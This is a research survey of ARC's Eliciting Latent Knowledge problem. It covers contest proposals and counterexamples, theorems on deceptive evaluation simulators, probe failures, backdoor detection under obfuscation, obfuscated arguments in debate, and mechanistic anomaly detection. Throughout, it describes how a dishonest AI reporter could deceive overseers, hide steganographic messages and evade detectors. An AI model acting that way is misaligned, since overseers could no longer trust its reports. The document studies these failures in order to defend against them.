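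The most popular winning idea was to train a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI. ARC's list of winners has 29 entries for individuals or teams, and 16 of them are in this family. In the usual version, an auxiliary model estimates the predictor's internal values from the reporter's answers, and training rewards the reporter if the estimates are accurate. Answers that use the predictor's state only as a source of random numbers don't help much, because an auxiliary model with limited computation can't recover the state from them.

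The reporter can still cheat through steganography, hiding a message in something that looks innocent. It could encode the predictor's values in its choice of words, or in arbitrary answers to questions about which people are unsure. ARC thought such channels were nearly always available, so entries that failed this way got only an honorable mention. The prizewinners closed these channels by limiting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. A reporter then has to hide its message in the choice of a complete and plausible story about the world. Questions about events on the far side of the moon would leave plenty of room for this, but a builder can exclude them as irrelevant. Questions about tampering are harder to exclude, and when tampering is plausible, the footage leaves many details open, including whether any occurred. ARC admitted that finding a suitable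 story might take too much computation in general, so to win, the breaker has to assume a world where the reporter can find one without too much computation.

Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a robber raises a screen showing fake footage, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two camera frames. The world has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, but the human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". Training could therefore penalize a reporter for giving very different answers when the predictor's internal values are almost the same.

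The breaker assumes a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes such a predictor's state but greatly changes what it represents, so an honest reporter has to change its answers abruptly. The builder could ask for a smoother representation, but it's unclear whether one always exists. A small change in a ball's momentum can also cause a sudden change in its position a few seconds later. ARC had not found any definition of continuity that reliably favors the direct translator.

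Several winners proposed limiting how many of the predictor's internal values the reporter reads. If the reporter can choose which values to read in each case, the counterexample to penalizing late variables applies almost unchanged, because a few values are sometimes enough to determine what a human will believe but not what is true. If the set of values is fixed for each question, the breaker assumes a predictor that keeps a list of claims in an internal language and stores a given fact in a place that depends on what else it inferred first. The builder can also give many reporters random subsets of the values, hoping that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. This fails if simulation needs far fewer values than translation, because almost every subset large enough for translation then also allows simulation.

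A related family of proposals compresses the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version should be enough to answer many questions, but not to reconstruct the footage and work out what a human would believe from it. In the breaker's counterexample, the compressor simulates a human, works out how probable the human would find each possible set of answers, and uses the shortest code for that distribution. This code contains only the answers, so it can be shorter than anything that supports direct translation. But the obvious way to compute it requires listing every possible world. ARC said it was not clear whether this counterexample was computationally feasible, and that the proposal did seem to make the bad reporter's job harder.

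Abram Demski's proposal tests the reporter by changing the predictor's state. People choose a question and an answer different from the reporter's current one, for example that the diamond is gone. A search finds the smallest change to the state that makes the reporter give that answer. The predictor then recomputes everything that depends on the change, and people judge whether the reporter's other answers are consistent with the new one. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that monitors one part of the computation as a signal. If the signal is normal, the reporter simulates a human who sees the footage. If the signal has been altered, it decodes the new answer from the alteration and simulates a human who takes that answer for granted. Altering the signal is the smallest available change, so the search selects it, and the reporter's other answers are all consistent with the new one.

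Other winners proposed training a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter, and keeping the difference between successive reporters simple. Direct translation may be the simplest option for a weak predictor. Switching to human simulation later requires a change of some minimum complexity, so if the steps between predictors are small enough, updating the translator should always be simpler. ARC compared this to a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will remain honest because staying honest takes only small updates.

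The breaker assumes that the predictor can acquire an entirely new way of making predictions. A model of the Game of Life that tracks moving objects might start to track individual cells as well, at first giving the new method very little weight. Although the predictor has changed only slightly, the honest reporter suddenly needs a second translator, and adding a human simulator for the new method is easier. The resulting reporter is honest about some of what the predictor knows and simulates a human for the rest.

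The remaining winning strategy has the predictor hand part of its work to a model that reasons in human concepts. An honest description gives that model useful work to do, whereas a human simulator has already done that work. But the predictor could get even more help by describing a fictitious room where a computer runs whatever calculation the predictor needs.

### Relying on people to think of something

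Some proposals depended on skilled interpreters. In one version of the proposal to reward an AI for a human-compatible ontology, "digital neuroscientists" would judge how easy its internals were to understand. Christiano replied that this might work if those people were good enough at their job, but that its success would then depend mostly on their progress. When a builder relies on the interpreters' ingenuity instead of specifying a concrete method that the breaker can try to get around, the counterexample is that the interpreters don't think of anything clever.

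After the contest, another reader asked about training many reporters and inspecting them to find the honest one. The answer was similar. ARC would more or less declare victory if people could tell a direct translator from a bad reporter by looking at them, but someone still has to explain how to do that.

This counterexample gives much less information than the others, because it describes neither a predictor nor a bad reporter. Like Shah's generic failure story, it works against any plan that leaves the human contribution unspecified. It is a fair move in the game, since the builder is supposed to provide a strategy and hasn't. But it doesn't show that interpreters would fail, so it is not evidence of a barrier to interpretability.

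### How much 197 entries count for

ARC reported that most submissions explored approaches it had also considered, and that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The submissions also contained perspectives, tricks and counterexamples new to ARC. The entrants had all started from the report by Christiano and colleagues, so their convergence is weaker evidence that few other strategies exist than it would be if they had worked independently.

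The contest page, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, also steered entrants away from better data and toward penalties based on the model's internal structure, and told them not to worry about predictors that do something more complicated than inference. These instructions were sensible for a contest that, according to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, but they also made it more likely that entrants would submit similar proposals and fail for similar reasons.

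A formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose each entry counts as 1 if it solves ELK and 0 if it doesn't, and the results of any two entries have correlation ρ. The average of *n* results is then only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for the contest. If we assume it is 0.1, the 197 entries count as 197/20.6, or about 9.6. The 30 proposals in the first evaluation would already count as about 7.7, so the other 167 would add less than two. With this correlation, even a million entries would count as fewer than ten.

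No entry solved ELK. If 197 *independent* attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 1.5%. With 9.6 attempts, the limit rises to roughly 27%. Even this limit applies only to proposals that people would write after reading the same material, which might never include a strategy that requires a different starting point.

The entries also had the same judge, ARC, which decided whether each one escaped the known counterexamples. ARC acknowledged that it made many fuzzy judgment calls and that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. Because ARC judged them all, more entries would not correct an error in its understanding of the problem.

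A dispute after the results showed that some of the refutations were provisional. One entrant had proposed learning which internal states *z* of the predictor are likely given a question *Q* and an answer *A*, with a penalty on computation. The system would then choose the answer that maximizes *P*(*A* | *Q*) · *P*(*z* | *Q*, *A*). The entrant argued that honesty takes less computation, because an honest model goes straight from "diamond" to the predictor's representation of a diamond, while a dishonest one has to work out all the worlds in which a human would say "diamond". ARC had grouped the proposal with those that steganography defeats. Christiano conceded that he might have misunderstood it and that it seemed more promising than those. He then sketched a different counterexample, which he said was not yet a formal description.

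The prizes are evidence against a single barrier that covers every strategy. ARC awarded 32 prizes to proposals that it thought handled all the listed counterexamples. A close variant of an old counterexample was enough to defeat some of them, such as those that let the reporter choose which values to read. To defeat others, the breaker had to assume that hiding messages in plausible stories is computationally feasible, that knowledge has no fixed location in the predictor, or that new ways of predicting appear all at once. These assumptions do not come from the recipe of modifying the human simulator, and for proposals based on compression, ARC was not sure that the required cheating was feasible.

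There might still be a deeper obstacle that explains all these failures. Every counterexample relied on a large mismatch between the predictor's concepts and human ones, and most also assumed that simulating a human takes much less computation than translating. But nobody had turned what the counterexamples had in common into an argument that also ruled out strategies not yet proposed. When a reader asked for ARC's overall view after the contest, Xu answered that ELK did not seem to have an easy solution, but that the team did not feel it had hit anything like a core obstruction. He put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three.

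## Theorems that confirm, narrow or bypass the informal counterexamples

The breaker's counterexamples rely on judgment at several points, for example about how fast translation gets more complex as the predictor grows. A proof removes the need for judgment in the steps it covers, and its assumptions indicate which steps it leaves open. Researchers have proved results close to several of the recurring counterexamples. Most of these results show that something like the bad reporter fits everything the builder measures, but not that training would find it.

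### Labels that are always correct

Friedl and colleagues derived their theorem about the evaluation simulator, the formal counterpart of the human simulator, from a more general lemma. Suppose two goals call for the same behavior in every training situation but very different behavior in some other situation. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then gets a perfect score in training, so a strategy that might return any agent with a perfect score might return this one. For ELK, the right goal is to give true answers and the wrong one is to match the evaluator's verdict, and these call for different answers wherever the evaluator makes a mistake.

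This proof depends mainly on its assumption about the strategy. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could return either. Developers who can't rule out the evaluation simulator before training therefore can't rule it out afterwards. In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues claim more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. The proof doesn't support this claim, because a strategy's inductive bias could still favor one of two agents that behave identically in training.

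The same framework also supports part of the builder's case. Suppose an agent's observations are enough to determine the answer to a question. An earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt shows that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under every change to its environment must have a nearly accurate model of that environment. The closer its reward is to the maximum, the smaller the errors in its probabilities. Once these errors are below one half, the agent considers the true answer most probable, so its honest answers are true. Rewarding true answers then rewards honest ones, as the builder hopes, provided that the evaluator knows which answers are true.

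Mistaken labels can change this. Suppose labelers get one answer in ten wrong at random. An agent that knows the truth still earns the most reward by telling it, because the truth matches nine labels in ten. Now suppose labelers almost always miss thefts that happen while the lights are out, and the agent has learned this. After such a theft, the label is almost always "yes", so every agent that maximizes its reward answers "yes". Friedl and colleagues call mistakes learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Only learnable mistakes force dishonesty in their theorem, so it is less alarming for builders whose labelers make rare, random errors.

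The results about capable agents and learnable mistakes also assume that the agent makes a single decision, its answer, and that this answer affects only the reward. They don't cover a system that both operates the vault and answers questions about it.

### Consistency without labels

If labels can mislead, a builder might do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a language model's knowledge by using the logical consistency of true answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes–no question into a pair of statements. For "Are cats mammals?", *x*⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and *x*⁻ is the question followed by "No".

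The language model reads both statements, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements, so that the two groups no longer form separate clusters. They then train a probe, a small function that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number *p* between 0 and 1. This number should be the probability that the statement is true. The probe's loss on each question is

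[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalizes low confidence. The loss is 0.25 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and zero when they are 1 and 0.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. The models' own answers, corrected for any tendency to favor one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions and wrong answers to them. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

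They argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies them. For any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, a probe can output *h* for *x*⁺ and 1 − *h* for *x*⁻. The two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. The table shows the probe's output for "Yes" for three such features. Its output for "No" is one minus that.

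| Question | Truth | What a person believes | A word added at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Is the diamond in the room? (after a hidden theft) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *n* questions there are 2*ⁿ* ways to answer them, and all of them have zero loss.

Real probes give outputs strictly between 0 and 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for these, using a slightly corrected loss that treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. Replacing each output *p* with 1 − *p* on any subset of the questions flips a probe's answers to those questions without changing the loss. Any probe can therefore be turned into another with the same loss and any desired pattern of answers. Burns and colleagues had noticed a special case of this. Their loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups of answers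 means "yes", so they reported the accuracy of the better labeling.

The theorems apply to every method that uses this loss alone to choose among unrestricted probes. But a probe that takes a weighted sum can't represent every pattern of answers, and Farquhar and colleagues note that their proof doesn't show which pattern training would find. They tested this on several models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing movie reviews, whose sentiment the probe was supposed to identify. On average, contrast-consistent search identified the sentiment no better than chance. In a substantial number of the 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values, the probe learned to identify the added word perfectly.

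In a more realistic version, Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes mostly learned her opinion instead of the sentiment. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations did contain the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes might only have detected whether the sentiment word in Alice's opinion matched the one in the statement, rather than representing her beliefs. In a model with additional training to follow instructions, the probes reliably picked up Alice's opinion only after she repeated it several times.

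The consistency loss may have contributed little to the method's success. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and the two gave similar answers. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the failures similarly. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, the word "Yes" or "No", but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

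A builder could add more consistency conditions, such as requiring the probe to respect the rules for "and", "or" and "if". But any assignment of true and false to *n* independent basic claims extends to a consistent assignment for all the claims built from them, so 2*ⁿ* possibilities would remain. Conditions that link the basic claims, such as that a diamond can't be in two places at once, would rule out most random patterns, including "Banana" and "Shed", but not a coherent false story. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups because this helps predict text, and these beliefs would often pass the same tests as the model's own knowledge.

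This confirms part of the breaker's case against consistency penalties, because consistency alone can't identify the truth. The hope in the ELK report rested on a further claim, that answering honestly might take the least computation of any way to stay consistent. The theorems don't account for how much computation a feature requires, so they neither support nor refute this claim.

### Simplicity and human preferences

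A complexity penalty might choose among reporters that labels and consistency cannot distinguish. Before ARC studied ELK, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a negative result about using simplicity to solve a similar problem. The problem was to infer what people want from what they do, given that they don't always act in their own interest.

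Their model of a person consists of a reward function *R*, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. A policy specifies what the person does in every situation. The observer knows the person's policy π completely and looks for a planner and reward function with *p*(*R*) = π. Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may like tea and plan sensibly, like coffee but always choose the worst available option, or have no preferences and a planner that outputs "tea" whatever the reward. Any reward function fits the policy when paired with a suitable planner.

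One might hope that the strange explanations are more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and show that some strange explanations are about as simple as possible. Their argument has two steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits the policy can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes only a little extra code, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy itself.
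2. Anyone who has the policy can build a strange pair with a little extra code. An example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy, together with a reward of zero for everything.

Suppose, for illustration, that the policy takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and each step adds 100 bits. Then every pair that fits takes at least 999,900 bits and the strange pair takes at most 1,000,100, so simplicity can't count much against it. Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the description.

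These proofs assume a reasonable programming language in which the basic operations are short. They do not establish how complex the right explanation is, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is considerably more complex than the strange ones. Their evidence is that it would have to specify the exact strength of every human bias, and that people disagree about what counts as rational. They also cite the long history of failed attempts to find a simple way to derive preferences from behavior, which they consider indicative but not a proof. This last argument has the same weakness as a list of refuted ELK strategies, because the failed attempts may share a feature that a successful one would lack.

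The result closely resembles the breaker's case against complexity penalties, where the human simulator fits the labels and is simpler than the direct translator, but the proof doesn't carry over. Someone with a correct planner and reward function can always build a strange pair from them while adding little complexity. They can't build a human simulator from a direct translator in a similar way, because the translator need not contain a model of how humans draw conclusions. The breaker therefore has to assume that the predictor is large and that translation keeps getting more complex as the predictor grows.

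Extra data also matters more in ELK than in explaining a person's policy. All the explanations of a policy predict the same actions in every situation, so observing more behavior can never separate them. In ELK, the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers about hidden tampering, so one trustworthy label for such a case would separate them, but the counterexample assumes that nobody can provide one.

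The closest parallel is contrast-consistent search, where the loss stays the same if every answer flips and so can't be used to tell truth from falsehood, just as simplicity can't be used to tell a reward from its opposite. In ELK, a few labels remove this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann instead propose adding assumptions about how people's choices relate to what they want. They infer that people already share such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's preferences. The result therefore gives builders a reason not to rely on simplicity alone, but it is not a barrier theorem for complexity penalties in ELK.

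### Detecting rare misbehavior

Even if training can't guarantee an honest reporter, people might be able to detect when a reporter is about to give a false answer. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a precise problem of this kind. A backdoor is a change to a program that makes it behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. They define a game between an attacker and a defender:

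1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function *f* from an agreed class. The function answers 0 or 1 to each input.
2. Chance picks a trigger from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function *f\** from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary random input or *f\** with the trigger, and has to determine which.

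The defender sees the complete code of the function, but never sees the two functions side by side. The order of the moves matters because an attacker who could pick the trigger, or see it before choosing *f*, could make the two cases look alike, and then no defender could do better than guessing.

A defender with unlimited computation can detect a backdoor that affects few enough inputs. The defender learns a new function from random examples of the given function's behavior, then compares the two on the suspicious input. The examples will usually miss a rare backdoor, so if the input triggers one, the new function will probably give the answer from before the backdoor was inserted, and the two will disagree. Repeating this many times and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of error. Rarer backdoors are easier to detect because a function that makes an exception for so few inputs is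 unusual within its class.

How rare the backdoor has to be depends on the class's VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million, the bound in the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 99.8% of the time. If it affects one input in 10,000, the bound guarantees no better than guessing. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant factor, no defender can improve on this dependence on *d* and the backdoor's frequency ε.

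A defender with limited computation may fail even where an unlimited one would succeed. The researchers show this for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, under two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that an efficient obfuscator exists, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behavior. The attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, then flips its output on the trigger. An efficient defender cannot detect the change. If the backdoor is rare enough, a defender with unlimited time could still win almost every round.

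Detection is still possible for some kinds of program. If the agreed class is efficiently learnable from examples, an efficient defense exists. There is an even faster one for decision trees, in which an input passes through a series of yes–no questions to a leaf that gives the answer. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰. The trigger must then reach a leaf at least 20 questions deep in either the original tree or the backdoored one, since otherwise the two trees would disagree on more inputs. A random input gets that deep in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time. The defender can therefore count the questions and reject any input that reaches 20. Whether an efficient defense exists for circuits with few layers is an open question.

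*f* and *f\** correspond only loosely to an honest reporter and a reporter that lies about a few hidden thefts. A human simulator may be wrong about every sufficiently clever theft, and these could be a large share of the plans that people consider. The search for plans also selects for footage that people will approve, so it may favor cases where the reporter fails instead of sampling them at random.

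The obfuscation result supports the breaker's use of obfuscated human simulators against some contest entries. Under standard assumptions, some programs have behavior that no efficient inspection can reveal, which limits any builder who wants a detection method for arbitrary programs. The result doesn't show that training produces such programs, and it doesn't cover methods that exploit the structure of trained networks.

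### Obfuscated arguments in debate

Researchers found an obstacle to debate informally and later designed a way around it. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a full argument that a human can check may be far too long for the systems to write out, even if they understand a short version of it. Recursive debate gets around this by having one system break the question into smaller ones and its opponent pick one whose answer seems wrong. The debate continues with that one, and the human only has to judge the small question at the end.

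In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. Much as in the builder–breaker game, they looked for ways a dishonest debater could win and changed the rules to prevent them. They fixed several problems but found one they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often produce an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Testing whether a number is prime is a standard example. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,633 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 92. These ranges are enough, because any factor above 92 would have to be paired with one below it. The last claim is false, since 8,633 is 89 × 97, which anyone can find by trying the numbers. A computer can quickly establish that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime, but may have no practical way to find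 a factor. Both debaters then know that one of the claims is false, but not which one. If there are 100 ranges, an honest debater who picks one at random finds the error only 1% of the time.

Recursive debate seemed to face a barrier because the dishonest debater needs little computation while the honest one has to solve an intractable problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras changed the honest debater's task in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

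In the example with 100 ranges, the estimator knows that the number isn't prime and can give each range a 99% probability of containing no factor. These probabilities imply that about one range does contain a factor, which contradicts the prover's argument. A prover who can't locate the factor has no reliable way to show that any particular 99% is wrong, because 99 of the 100 ranges are free of factors. The difficulty of locating the error therefore protects the honest debater, whereas before it protected the dishonest one. The estimator's probabilities only have to be good enough that no debater with limited computation can distinguish them from the facts, a condition called computational indistinguishability.

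Under the protocol, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses, but only under a stability assumption. Roughly, an argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change its conclusion. In the outline of the proof, a prover who obfuscates again in the next round can shift the estimator's probability by at most 1/*q*², where *q* is the number of smaller claims. With 100 claims, this is one part in 10,000 for each claim, or at most 1% in total if the errors add up, which wouldn't change the conclusion of an argument that tolerates a 1% error.

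Many correct arguments are not stable. A proof with 100 necessary steps fails if any one of them is wrong. If the steps are independent and the estimator can reach only 99% confidence in each, it will give the whole proof a probability of about 37%, even if every step is correct. An honest prover with no better argument might therefore be unable to defend a true claim. The theorem assumes that a stable argument exists, so how serious this problem is depends on how many important questions have one. The obstacle that Barnes and Christiano found still applies to protocols where the honest debater has to point to the error. Prover–estimator debate is outside that family, much as a program with "if" was outside the family of programs that could not compute the maximum.

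The recipe of simulating the labeling process already allows for debates that work, so the new protocol doesn't affect it. Better debates might teach people more of what the predictor knows, so the breaker would need a predictor with less accessible knowledge. But a reporter that predicts how each debate will end would still match every label.

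## How the Alignment Research Center changed course after the counterexamples

None of these theorems settles whether ELK has a worst-case solution. What ARC did next offers some evidence, because its researchers had both proposed solutions and looked for counterexamples, and had published forecasts of how the search would go.

### Forecasts and what came of them

In *My research methodology*, Christiano expected that even a failed search would probably identify some "hard cases", simple situations where it seems inevitable that an AI will deceive people and resist correction. In the ELK report, he and his coauthors hoped to have either a solution or a clear account of the difficulty by the end of 2022. The table lists the probabilities that ARC's researchers gave then and later. These probabilities are for different claims, so they don't form a single trend.

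| When | Whose estimate | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Christiano | ARC can find an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story | 25–50% |
| December 2021 | Christiano | A worst-case solution to ELK exists | About 50% |
| December 2021 | Christiano | A year's work brings major progress | 25% |
| 2022, after the contest | Xu | The whole problem is solvable in the worst case | About 33% |
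| 2025 | ARC researchers, as a former colleague remembered it | ARC's ambitious plans succeed | 10–20% |
| 2026 | Christiano | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete | About 10% |

By the end of 2022, ELK had neither a solution nor a clear account of why it was difficult. The lack of major progress within a year was not surprising, since its estimated chance was only 25%. The lack of either outcome was more surprising, because Christiano had expected a theoretical problem like this to yield one or the other. He had allowed, though, that worst-case alignment might be as hard as P versus NP, which has so far yielded neither.

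### From reporters to explanations

During 2022, ARC moved from designing reporters to looking for explanations of what the predictor does. The ELK report had no good account of what a reason is, and ARC hoped to find one in heuristic arguments.

A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by deduction and treats two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. ARC calls this default the presumption of independence. For example, suppose we want to know how often a number near a million is the smaller of two twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2. About one number in 13.8 near a million is prime. If whether a number is prime were unrelated to whether the number two above it is prime, about one in 190 would start a pair.

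But a prime of this size is odd, so the number two above it is odd too. This doubles the second number's chance of being prime and raises the estimate to one in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about one in 127, and the corrections for larger primes bring it to about one in 145. This is close to the actual frequency, although nobody has even proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. Each correction accounts for a connection that the previous estimate left out.

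*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) asked whether a general procedure could make estimates in this way without also accepting bad arguments. The Alignment Research Center described this problem as central to its approach to ELK at the time. With a solution, an algorithm could use explanations of a network even if no person understood those explanations.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

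Mechanistic anomaly detection tests whether a model produced an output for the usual reasons. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this idea to the SmartVault. Researchers would find an explanation for the predictor's output on a set of trusted runs, then check whether the same explanation accounts for its output on a new run.

Suppose the vault has four cameras, and all four show the diamond in the trusted runs. The predictor has an internal value *d* that is 1 when the diamond is on the pedestal and 0 when it isn't, but nobody knows what *d* represents. When *d* is 1, the predictor's computation makes all four cameras show the diamond. When *d* is 0, each camera has a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing a diamond because of a random glitch. The value of *d* therefore explains why the cameras agree in the trusted runs.

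Now consider two new plans. In both, the predicted footage shows the diamond on all four cameras.

- The first plan locks the door. Here *d* is 1, and the usual explanation covers the footage.
- The second plan removes the diamond and sends a recording to every camera. Here *d* is 0, so the usual explanation would need four independent glitches, which have a probability of one in a trillion. The detector flags the plan.

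A human simulator would answer "yes" to both plans, but the detector distinguishes them without anyone translating *d* into human terms. This avoids the ontology mismatch counterexample. It also avoids the counterexamples to complexity penalties, because the detector doesn't require a direct translator to be simpler than a simulator. The recipe of simulating the labeling process doesn't apply directly either, since training doesn't reward a reporter for matching labels.

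The approach still needs trusted runs in which the diamond really was safe. It can also raise false alarms. If the owner installs a new lighting system, the cameras may show a safe diamond for a slightly different reason. The detector must ignore this harmless change but still flag the recording.

A deeper problem is that two mechanisms may be too hard to tell apart, a possibility ARC considered in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022). Number theory has an example of two mechanisms with the same result. If *n* is prime, *aⁿ* − *a* is divisible by *n* for every whole number *a*. The same is true of 561, even though it is not prime (3 × 11 × 17). A program that only checks this property would accept both 561 and any prime, although they have the property for different reasons.

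In this case, the intermediate steps show the difference. When 2 is raised to the powers 35, 70, 140 and 280 and each result is divided by 561, the remainders are 263, 166, 67 and 1. So the square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1. When the divisor is prime, only numbers with remainders of 1 or −1 have such squares, so 561 cannot be prime. Mathematicians found a fast test based on this fact about primes, but there may be pairs of mechanisms that no fast test can tell apart. If protecting a diamond and faking its picture were such a pair, the breaker would have a counterexample to mechanistic anomaly detection under the worst-case standard.

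### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

All of this assumes there is an explanation to find. According to ARC's no-coincidence principle, when a computation does something that a simple heuristic argument makes extremely unlikely, there is a structural reason for it. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) turns one version of this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates that never send two different inputs to the same output.

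Let *C* be a reversible circuit that takes 3*n* bits and outputs 3*n* bits. It has the property *P*(*C*) if no input ending in *n* zeros has an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The conjecture claims that there is a polynomial-time algorithm *V*, which receives a circuit *C* and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every *C* with the property *P*(*C*), there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, for which *V*(*C*, π) = 1
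- for 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, there is no such π.

For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs thoroughly, about one in 1,024 of these would have an output ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 violations of the property. The probability of no violations would be less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰. According to the principle, a circuit with no violations must therefore be special in some way, and π should be able to describe how.

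*V* may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it rejects almost all random circuits whatever the advice, so it doesn't have to prove that the property holds. Obfuscation alone doesn't refute the conjecture, because if someone scrambles a circuit that has the property for a simple reason, π can contain the original circuit and the random choices used to scramble it. The conjecture requires only that good advice exists and leaves open how to find it.

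In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed replacing random circuits with random neural networks. They proved that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs if each neuron applies a suitable nonlinear function, called an activation function, to its input. Such networks could serve as the unremarkable cases that *V* must reject.

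The conjecture leaves much less to judgment than the builder–breaker game does. Refuting it means proving that no algorithm *V* works, which could be extremely difficult but doesn't require deciding whether a story about a future AI is plausible.

### Competing with random sampling

*Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a more measurable goal that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted that year. It starts with a detector that classifies a model's output as catastrophic or not. Developers would search for situations in which the model is most likely to cause a catastrophe, while training the model to make catastrophes less likely. The obvious way to measure the probability of a catastrophe is to try random inputs, but this can take an enormous number of them if catastrophes are rare.

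Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, so random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, using only about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results. ARC hopes to find and use much more complicated structure automatically.

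Its matching sampling principle conjectures that this is always possible, in the sense that an estimator that uses structure can do at least as well as sampling. Let *M* be a network architecture with parameters θ, and let its input consist of a context *c* and a remaining part *x*. The estimator *G* tries to determine the network's average output over random *x* for a given context. For every architecture there should be an estimator *G*, and for every θ an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

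1. *G* takes at most about as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its average squared error over random contexts is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output, which is the error that sampling would have with 1/ε² inputs.
3. *G* is mechanistic.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator works from the network's structure and never assumes that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with only a rough argument that the average is 0 would return 100 divided by the number of possible inputs. It can return 1 only if it is given a structural reason to expect a 1 on every input.

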